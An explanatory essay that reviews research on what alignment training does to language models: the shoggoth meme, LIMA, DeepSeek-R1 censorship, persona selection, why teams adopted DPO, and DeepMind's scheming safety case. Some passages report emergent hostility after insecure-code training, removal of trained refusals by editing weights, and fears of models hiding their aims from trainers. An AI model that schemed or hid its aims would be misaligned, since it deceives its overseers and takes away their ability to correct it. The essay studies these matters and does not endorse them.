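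The drawing began as a joke among people who follow AI but soon became an explainer. *Shoggoth with Smiley Face* (Goujon and Ricci, 2024) traces the drawing's history through 1,271 posts and 630 images. In February 2023, a user called anthrupad drew a more elaborate version with labels. The monster's body stood for pretraining on internet text, a human face for training on example answers, and the smiley for RLHF. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, used this version to explain the stages of training in a thread with nearly 700,000 views.

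The blogger Scott Alexander had used the drawing to make a different point in *Janus Simulators*, an essay about the pseudonymous writer Janus's theory that a pretrained model can produce many characters but isn't any of them. In Alexander's account, RLHF punishes the bad characters until the model always plays a helpful assistant. Lambert prefers this version in *What's With the Shoggoths?*, a bonus lecture for his course. He thinks the drawing leaves open whether training conceals an agent that was already there, selects one character from many, or constructs a new one.

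### LIMA and its thousand examples

The claim about style comes from "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment", in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment then teaches it which of the formats it already knows to use with people. If so, they reasoned, a small set of examples should be enough to align the model.

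"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes training the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers. Of these, 750 came from online forums and the how-to site wikiHow, the researchers wrote 200, and 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the answers were all in the style of a helpful assistant. The researchers did not use a reward model or reinforcement learning.

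Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other systems on 300 new prompts. They preferred GPT-4's answer to LIMA's 57% of the time, and preferred LIMA's or called a tie the other 43%. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, LIMA won or tied 65% of the time. GPT-4 gave similar results when used as the judge.

This was an impressive result for so little data, and Zhou and colleagues wrote that it "strongly supports" their hypothesis. The hypothesis does predict that a few examples will be enough, but the result doesn't rule out other explanations, such as that a few examples might also change what a model can do. The judges chose the answers they preferred, which is a reasonable test of a chat assistant but a poor test of whether training improved the model's reasoning or added to its knowledge.

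The paper also has little evidence about safety, which many readers would expect a paper with "alignment" in its title to cover. Only 13 of the training examples showed the model declining a harmful request. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that LIMA was less robust than commercial products and that good examples take a lot of work to write.

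People have since attached claims to the slogan that the experiments didn't test. The tutorial *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) introduces LIMA with a story about students who learn more from a teacher's simple advice than from a lot of poor material. It adds that fewer, more diverse examples reduce the risk of introducing biases. That may be true, but Zhou and colleagues tested how helpful the answers were, not how biased they were.

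### Later tests of the hypothesis

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) tested the hypothesis on tasks with right or wrong answers. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems. The first solved 14.7% of new problems and the second solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's judging instructions, it preferred the less accurate model 84.4% of the time and the more accurate one 0.24% of the time. Comparisons of this kind had supported the hypothesis, but this one did not reflect the threefold difference in accuracy.

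Raghavendra and colleagues found that models mastered the format of an answer after about 100 examples, while their accuracy kept rising with thousands more. They call the superficial alignment hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification", but allow that the models may have improved by learning to use abilities they already had.

Their test of new knowledge is similarly hard to interpret. They report that a model already trained on multistep questions was better than the base model at learning and using news from after its pretraining. But before either model had seen the news, the trained one scored 27% on multistep questions about it, compared with 12% for the base model, so some of its advantage did not come from learning new facts.

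Part of the trouble is that "knowledge" and "superficial" have no agreed meaning. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a quantity:

complexity of a task, given a model = length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score using that model

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or adjustments to the model. The hypothesis is then that a short program is enough for many difficult tasks once a pretrained model is available.

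By this measure, the hypothesis is well supported for good performance but poorly supported for the best performance. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much information as a paragraph of plain text, raised the accuracy of the pretrained Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on school maths problems. Without such a program, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. But SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself, to reach its highest score. After alignment training, about 10,000 bits were enough to bring SmolLM3 close to its new, higher best score. The developers had included practice data for this test, which may explain part of the improvement. The program lengths are upper limits, because nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist.

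Even a short program can change a model's behaviour completely, just as one instruction can make it refuse every request. So the small amount of information in alignment training isn't evidence that its effects are small. Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe their models as "adapted" rather than "aligned" to avoid confusion with AI safety. They tested maths, translation and instruction following, so their results don't show that safety is easy to add.

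Other studies give mixed evidence on whether later training can teach a model anything fundamentally new. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites one in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes and another in which small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. The answer may depend on the task and the amount of training.

### Changes in how a model uses what it knows

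A model can contain information that its answers don't reflect. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) studies this in six pretrained models and their aligned versions. It compares the models' answers with the results of probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a model's internal activity.

In one test, the models judged whether statements, including negated ones, were true. Probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several pretrained models answered badly until alignment training fixed their answers. In the other test, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The probes again did well, but alignment training made the models' answers worse on average.

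These results fit the idea that pretraining supplies most of the information and later training changes how a model uses it, but not the picture of a coating on the outside. In two models with published intermediate versions, Laubrock combined the early layers of one version with the later layers of another. The harm to the authorship judgements came mainly from changes in the early layers, far from where the model produces its answer. Other researchers can't repeat the authorship test exactly because Laubrock can't share the texts, but the test with true and false statements uses public data.

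### Filters that come off and training that doesn't

Lin lists the "removable filter on a neutral core" as one of six misconceptions and thinks it confuses two kinds of safeguard. A developer can run a separate program that checks prompts and answers and blocks some of them, and can switch it off without changing the model. RLHF and training on example answers change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so they produce a different model. Lin adds that the pretrained model was never neutral, because it had already absorbed the norms and omissions of its training text.

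The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 has both kinds of safeguard. In the official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. People who download the model avoid those filters, but it still tends to refuse such questions or give the party line, because some of the censorship is in the weights. Independent groups have reduced this censorship by further training or by editing the weights, and report that the model kept most of its other abilities. Lin concludes that the censorship is a substantial part of what the model learned, but people can partly edit it.

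The fact that training changes shared weights doesn't show how deep the change goes, since a small change might be easy to reverse. Some developers instead leave the original weights alone and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they can remove afterwards. Removing the adapter undoes the training, including any useful skills it added. Lin's practical advice, which avoids this problem, is to keep any external filters the same and measure how the model differs before and after training.

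Lin describes the filter picture as common but quotes nobody who holds it. He illustrates the other five misconceptions with publishers' policies, but found no explicit example of this one in them.

### Where safety training is shallow

The mask metaphor is a fair description of some safety behaviour. The DeepSeek-R1 edits show that people with access to a model's weights can sometimes remove trained refusals with little loss of other abilities. Training can also change a model's answers about a subject while leaving related associations in place.

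Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligning to What?* that preference training shifted a model's overt racial associations but left the covert ones in much the same pattern. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO and two other preference methods. To measure overt bias, they named a racial group and checked which character traits the model associated with it. To measure covert bias, they gave the model tweets in African American English and in Standard American English and checked which traits it associated with the writers. The training data rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness in general, so the experiment can't show whether training aimed at dialect prejudice would change the covert associations more.

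Other safety behaviour extends beyond the assistant's usual role. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a document containing extremely dangerous instructions, with no user or assistant in the text. Claude always changed the subject, whereas a model that had learned good behaviour only as a way of conversing might have continued the document.

### Nothing underneath, or something hiding

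People can draw opposite conclusions from the shoggoth. Someone who focuses on the small mask may think alignment training hardly matters, and so may not check whether it has changed the model's abilities or values. A contributor to a linguistics mailing list explained the drawing this way in *Meme in AI*, calling the mask "only a superficial alteration".

Someone who focuses on the monster may think the mask hides a fixed character with its own aims. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask*, a 2026 post, connects the drawing with the fear that a model could pursue its own objectives while acting aligned for its trainers. A writer quoted in *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients* concluded that, because people only talk to the mask, they can't know whether the shoggoth is "in agony or ecstasy". A commenter replied that this doesn't follow from Janus's theory. It doesn't follow from Tetraspace's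 drawing either, since anyone who attributes particular aims to the monster is claiming to understand it.

In *Why do we assume there is a “real” shoggoth behind the LLM?*, LessWrong user Robert_AIZI argued that the shoggoth drawing improved on the naive belief that the AI is the friendly mask, but wrongly assumed a single coherent entity inside. He suggested that the model might be "masks all the way down". The writer Gwern objected that masks don't compute, so something beneath them must be doing the acting. Both could be right, because a network can produce every character without having goals of its own.

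The different accounts of training predict different observations:

| If alignment training… | …researchers should find that |
|---|---|
| only adds style | a few examples are enough, and the effects stay within conversations |
| disguises a fixed character | the same aims appear before and after training, whatever role the model plays |
| selects a character | training on one narrow habit also shifts other traits typical of people with that habit |
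| builds something new | the trained model has abilities or internal features that the pretrained one lacked |

Marks and colleagues favour selection, and their best evidence is an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code. The model's outputs then included wishes to harm people, even in conversations unrelated to programming. A later study found that an internal feature behind such hostility also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Training seems to have moved the model towards a kind of character it had already learned. There is also some evidence that training constructs something new, but in one comparison fewer than 1% of the internal features were specific to the trained model.

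Marks and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual markers of a conversation, and the model continued the text as if it were part of a software file. A creature with steady aims of its own would have no obvious reason to do that.

In another test, a user offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it liked if a coin landed heads and one it disliked if the coin landed tails. The user's message broke off just before the result, and the researchers had the model continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the trained model consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the pretrained model usually split close to evenly between the two.

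The preference affected text that wasn't the assistant's, so training had added more than a conversational style. The preference can't have been an original aim that training disguised, because the pretrained model didn't have it. But Marks and colleagues point out that a believer in the shoggoth could say the whole model had adopted the assistant's preferences, and they don't think their observations settle the matter. A character that hid its aims during every test would be even harder to rule out, and finding it would probably require looking inside the model.

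Nobody seems to have measured what researchers infer from the drawing. Goujon and Ricci studied posts and images, which show how the drawing spread but not what its viewers came to believe. Regular use of the word "shoggoth" also reveals little about what a person believes. In a comment on *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, a member of the Lightcone team, which runs LessWrong, says that they say "shoggoth" instead of "LLM" partly to avoid specifying which model they used. A randomised trial like the medical ones could show some researchers the drawing and others a literal description of the training, then ask both groups to predict results such as the change in a model's maths score after preference training.

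## Do teams adopt techniques because of slogans or results?

A memorable title might lead a team to try a technique, keep using it after something better comes along, or feel safe skipping a check. Evidence for one of these effects isn't evidence for the others. DPO is a good test case because its paper has a famous subtitle and several teams have published their reasons for using DPO.

Much of this account of DPO's history comes from Lambert, who co-wrote the paper on the first popular DPO model and worked on several later ones. He therefore knows the events well but also had a stake in them.

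### Five months without a popular model

When Rafailov and colleagues released the DPO paper in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, according to Lambert. Most of the open models that people called aligned had been trained only on example answers. DPO looked like a way to avoid the hardest parts of RLHF. In November 2023, Lambert wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, that "tons of parties wanted DPO to just work better" and that people had kept asking when someone would use it in a notable large model.

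DPO therefore attracted interest before anyone had built a well-known model with it. The paper's title may have helped, but an easier method would probably have appealed to struggling teams even with a duller title.

A team at Hugging Face released Zephyr, the first DPO model that others widely copied, in October 2023. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) describe training the seven-billion-parameter model on preferences from GPT-4, with no human labels. A training run typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs, the chips used for AI. On MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 marks answers out of 10, Zephyr scored 7.34, while Llama2-Chat-70B, a model ten times as large that Meta had trained with RLHF, scored 6.86. The team released the model, data, code and tutorials.

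A month later, the Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 2, which included a DPO model with 70 billion parameters. Its developers copied Zephyr's settings, which nobody could have worked out from DPO's title or theorem. These included a learning rate about 600 times lower than the usual default. The first run at that size worked, and Lambert wrote that this had never happened before in his career.

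The timing suggests that a tested recipe mattered more than the DPO paper's title in getting DPO into widely used models. The title had been public for five months before Zephyr was released, while Tülu 2 followed Zephyr within weeks. But Zephyr combined a good result, a low price, working code and suitable data, so its success can't show which of these persuaded people.

Lambert writes in his book that DPO's greatest impact was to make experiments with this kind of training easier to start. Adding it to existing software took about four to six lines of code. Latent Space's *RLHF 201*, another explainer, calls DPO the "GPU Poor" version of RLHF, meaning it is for people without much computing power.

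He also doubts that DPO itself was responsible for the first successes. In *Do we need RL for RLHF?* (Interconnects, late 2023), he attributes the success of Zephyr and Tülu 2 to better data and a search for good settings, and considers it partly chance that both used DPO.

Sequence likelihood calibration, or SLiC-HF, offers a rough comparison because it is a similar method with a less memorable name. It also came out in May 2023, and Lambert considers it technically the first modern method of this type, but he says it "did not catch on" because of a combination of factors. The name could be one of them, but the two methods also differed in their mathematics and available software, and comparing a single pair can't show how much each difference mattered.

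Some DPO users may not have absorbed its subtitle. Lambert writes that people often misunderstand DPO as training the language model directly, without learning a reward model, which contradicts the subtitle. The word "direct" in the main title may encourage this misunderstanding. He doesn't say how many people make the mistake, but those who do can't have chosen DPO because they believed the subtitle.

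Methods can also spread without a successful name. Lambert proposed calling DPO and its relatives "direct alignment algorithms" and admits that the name "didn't stick much", but researchers kept developing and using these methods.

### When a result becomes a slogan

Zephyr's main result was easy to repeat without its limits, so the model's success doesn't clearly show that teams adopt techniques because of results rather than slogans. Tunstall and colleagues report in their abstract that Zephyr surpassed Llama2-Chat-70B on MT-Bench. On AlpacaEval, the other chat test, Zephyr won 90.6% of its comparisons and the larger model won 92.7%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Zephyr was also much worse than the leading commercial models at maths and programming.

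GPT-4 scored both chat tests, and its ratings had also supplied Zephyr's training preferences. Zephyr might therefore have learned to give answers that GPT-4 rates highly rather than answers that people find helpful. Interconnects described this at the time as a possible form of contamination. A team that copied Zephyr because a small model had beaten a large one was relying on a real measurement, but it still needed to know that GPT-4 had done the scoring.

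People can also leave out conditions when they repeat a later team's findings. Meta's researchers reported that DPO had performed better than PPO for their Llama 3 models, "especially on instruction following benchmarks". *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models for other academic disciplines, briefly describes the same choice, stating that DPO needs less computing for large models "and performs better". Without the qualification, a reader could assume that DPO's advantage was equally clear on every kind of task.

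### Attention from influencers

Before a team can try a technique, someone on it has to notice the paper. In *Position: AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) studied over 8,000 papers that AK and Aran Komatsuzaki had shared from their popular Twitter (now X) accounts.

Weissburg and colleagues paired each shared paper with an unshared one that was similar on nine variables: year, venue, open access, number of authors, subject, and four measures of the authors' citation records. Papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their matches. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12. In their abstract, the researchers describe the shared papers' medians as two to three times higher, but the ratios are about 1.7 and 2.6.

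Half of the papers appeared on the accounts within a day of release, so the influencers weren't simply picking papers that already had many citations. They could still have picked papers that were going to do well anyway. Matching can't remove unmeasured differences, and Weissburg and colleagues give novelty, contribution and hype as examples. An exciting result or a catchy title could attract both an influencer and later citations, even if the post had no effect.

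The researchers compared peer-review scores to check that the papers were of similar quality, and found no significant difference. But they had scores for only 939 of the 7,222 pairs, or 13%.

They also used the scores to adjust their estimates of the effect of sharing itself. Before this adjustment, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely to be above the median for citations and 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth. The adjustment reduced the estimates, but they stayed above zero. The adjustment works only if the unmeasured differences affect review scores and citations in the same way. A memorable title might attract citations without impressing reviewers, and the adjustment would then miss the title's influence.

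Weissburg and colleagues also mention two randomised trials outside machine learning in which tweeting about papers had no significant effect on citations. They argue that machine learning researchers use social media much more, so the effect could be larger in their field. That is plausible, but a similar trial with machine learning papers would be better evidence.

Even if sharing brings in citations, researchers can cite a technique without believing the claims about it or using it. Yang and colleagues, for example, cite the DPO paper to dispute its claim about RLHF. The study of sharing supports the idea that attention influences which papers people discuss and perhaps try, but it didn't follow any team's choice of method or compare different titles for the same paper.

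### The reasons that large teams gave

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which covers models with up to 405 billion parameters, Meta's researchers explain why they chose DPO. They wanted a simple process and considered reinforcement learning less stable and harder to scale. They also tried PPO and similar methods and found that DPO performed better and needed less computing power for large models.

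The Llama 3 team trained a separate reward model even though DPO is best known for not needing one. For each prompt, the language model usually generated between 10 and 30 answers, and the reward model picked the best. The team trained the language model on these selected answers before using DPO. They repeated this process for six rounds, with new human preferences each time. DPO's promise of a single formula and a fixed set of comparisons describes only one part of that process.

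The Tülu 3 team chose length-normalised DPO for its "relative simplicity and speed compared to approaches such as PPO". *Tulu 3* (2024) also reports tests of several methods on an early version of the model. Length-normalised DPO divides each answer's log-probability by its length, which helps prevent a bias towards long answers. SimPO, another method tested, does not use a reference policy.

| Method | Settings tried | Average score on the tests |
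|---|---|---|
| Model before preference training | – | 55.7 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 and 55.5 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 and 52.9 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

The original form of DPO made the model slightly worse, and the team didn't use it. This is good evidence that a famous title wasn't enough to keep a method in the recipe. It is weaker evidence that the variant is better, because the team tried six settings for the variant and only one for the original. The variant's scores differed by more than ten points across settings, so the original might also have worked with another setting.

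A preference for simple methods can influence comparisons between techniques. In a test of DPO against PPO, the Tülu 3 team trained the reward model for PPO once and didn't try to improve it. Teams try more settings when a method is quick to run, which makes them more likely to find one that works.

### What stated reasons can show

The Llama 3 and Tülu 3 reports show that both teams compared DPO with other methods, but not why DPO was among the candidates or whether the teams already expected it to win. The teams wrote their explanations after making their choices, and Meta's reasons closely resemble the advantages that Rafailov and colleagues had advertised. Meta's researchers might have discovered these advantages for themselves, or might have believed in them from the start and looked for confirmation. Meta's explanation of the choice gives no scores for DPO or PPO.

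A technical report also presents a company's work to the public. Lambert describes RLHF as a "technical and storytelling tool" for deploying AI systems. Simplicity and good test results are respectable reasons to give for choosing a method, but a team is unlikely to write that it tried one because everyone online was talking about it.

Teams that gave up on DPO have less reason to publish an explanation, so published accounts probably overstate its success. Interconnects mentions a company that tried DPO and decided against it. It also quotes the team behind Starling, a seven-billion-parameter model from late 2023. The team found that DPO brought no significant improvement over their starting model, so they chose a reinforcement learning method instead. The starting model had already had a related kind of training, which they thought might explain the lack of improvement.

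Lambert's book cites several comparisons that contradict Meta's, in which reinforcement learning did slightly better than DPO. He thinks teams can still reasonably use DPO, because it lets them test changes to their data more quickly. If so, a team could choose DPO even though it knows another method gives better results.

### DPO in newer models

DPO was still in use in 2025, but often as one stage among several. Lambert's 2026 lecture gives these examples of open models:

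| Model | Date | How the developers used DPO |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 3 | July 2025 | On written-out reasoning, after training on example answers |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | On written-out reasoning, after training on example answers |
| LFM2 | November 2025 | In length-normalised form, before reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers |
| Nemotron 3 | December 2025 | Together with a related method, on data scored by a reward model |

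Lambert says DPO rarely comes up at the leading laboratories. He suggests most have enough engineers to use methods that can produce better models, and he expects the rise of reasoning models, which developers train mainly with reinforcement learning, to shift more effort to those methods. He presents this as a hypothesis, and companies seldom publish their full methods. But if he is right, DPO's role shrank while its paper's title stayed as memorable as ever, which suggests a slogan has limited power to keep a method in use.

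The history of Olmo 3 shows how experiments can change a technique after a team adopts it. In *Research in the Wild*, Geng and Lambert (2026) describe an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 76.0% on school maths problems. When they trained it on example answers from a weaker model, its score fell to 70.3%. They then used DPO, with the weaker model's answers as the chosen ones and an even weaker model's as the rejected ones, and the score rose to 81.5%.

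They concluded that the difference in quality between the two answers matters more than how good the better one is. Olmo 3's developers adopted this way of making pairs. According to Lambert's book, the SmolLM 3 team independently arrived at the same pairing, with chosen answers from a 32-billion-parameter model and rejected answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The recipe is so counterintuitive that both teams are unlikely to have reached it without results to guide them.

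Geng and Lambert also found that a method's success depends on the rest of training. One version of their model did worse than another after training on example answers, but much better after both were trained with DPO. A team that relied on a paper's title, or tested each stage in isolation, could have discarded the better starting point for DPO.

### Checks that teams made and missed

A slogan could do more harm by making a check seem unnecessary than by leading a team to try a poor method, since the team can drop a method that tests badly. The DPO reports offer little evidence that slogans led teams to skip checks. Meta's researchers knew that DPO can make a model less likely to produce the answers people chose, and they added a term to the loss to prevent this. They also noticed that the model sometimes repeated itself or stopped abruptly, so they changed how DPO treated the formatting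 symbols they thought were responsible.

Zephyr is a more troubling case because its developers called the model "aligned", by which they mainly meant helpful, without considering whether it produced harmful answers or illegal advice. They acknowledged this and explained that suitable training data would be harder to obtain. Interconnects later described Zephyr as the clearest outlier on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, and linked this to the removal of refusals from its training data. Someone who knew only that DPO had "aligned" Zephyr might not have thought to test its safety, but nobody has shown that a user made this mistake.

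Teams also failed to check popular data that they reused. Zephyr and Tülu 2 were both trained on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset that included some questions from TruthfulQA, a test their developers used to evaluate them. The Tülu 3 team later used a version of the dataset without those questions. The earlier teams made this error because they trusted a shared dataset, and they could have made it whatever the training method was called.

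Outside DPO, Kaur's survey about deploying models and Barez's count of medical papers that rely on chain of thought suggest that people sometimes trust explanations too readily. But neither study traced that trust to a slogan.

### How a safety claim grew broader

Wording matters especially in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one for the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. It addressed scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

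*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) compares the text of the safety case with the diagram that summarises its argument. The abstract describes the model as "almost certainly incapable" of the harm in question, which leaves room for a small chance of error. The claim at the top of the diagram, that a model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", leaves no such room.

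The diagram also covers more kinds of harm than the text does. In the text, DeepMind's researchers frequently specify "severe harm via scheming", but the diagram omits "via scheming". If an employee deliberately used the model to help with a cyberattack, that would be human misuse rather than scheming, so the narrower claim wouldn't cover it. But someone who read only the diagram could think the safety case had ruled it out.

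The diagram also describes a broader setting. It uses the placeholders "AI model X" and "deployment Y", but the evidence came from particular models and the text was about internal use. A reader who filled in a different model or a public release would get a claim that DeepMind hadn't tested.

Barrett and colleagues thought the broader claim about harm was intentional. One of the safety case's authors had clarified its main claim for them before the review began. As they understood it, DeepMind assumed that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was aligned or scheming. That could explain why the diagram doesn't mention scheming, but it doesn't explain how "almost certainly incapable" became "could not".

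The effect on decisions is unknown. DeepMind cited the safety case in Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, a public summary of the model and its testing, but Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether the company used it when deciding to deploy the model. They found a difference in wording that could mislead someone who looked only at the diagram, but no evidence that anyone had skipped a check because of it.
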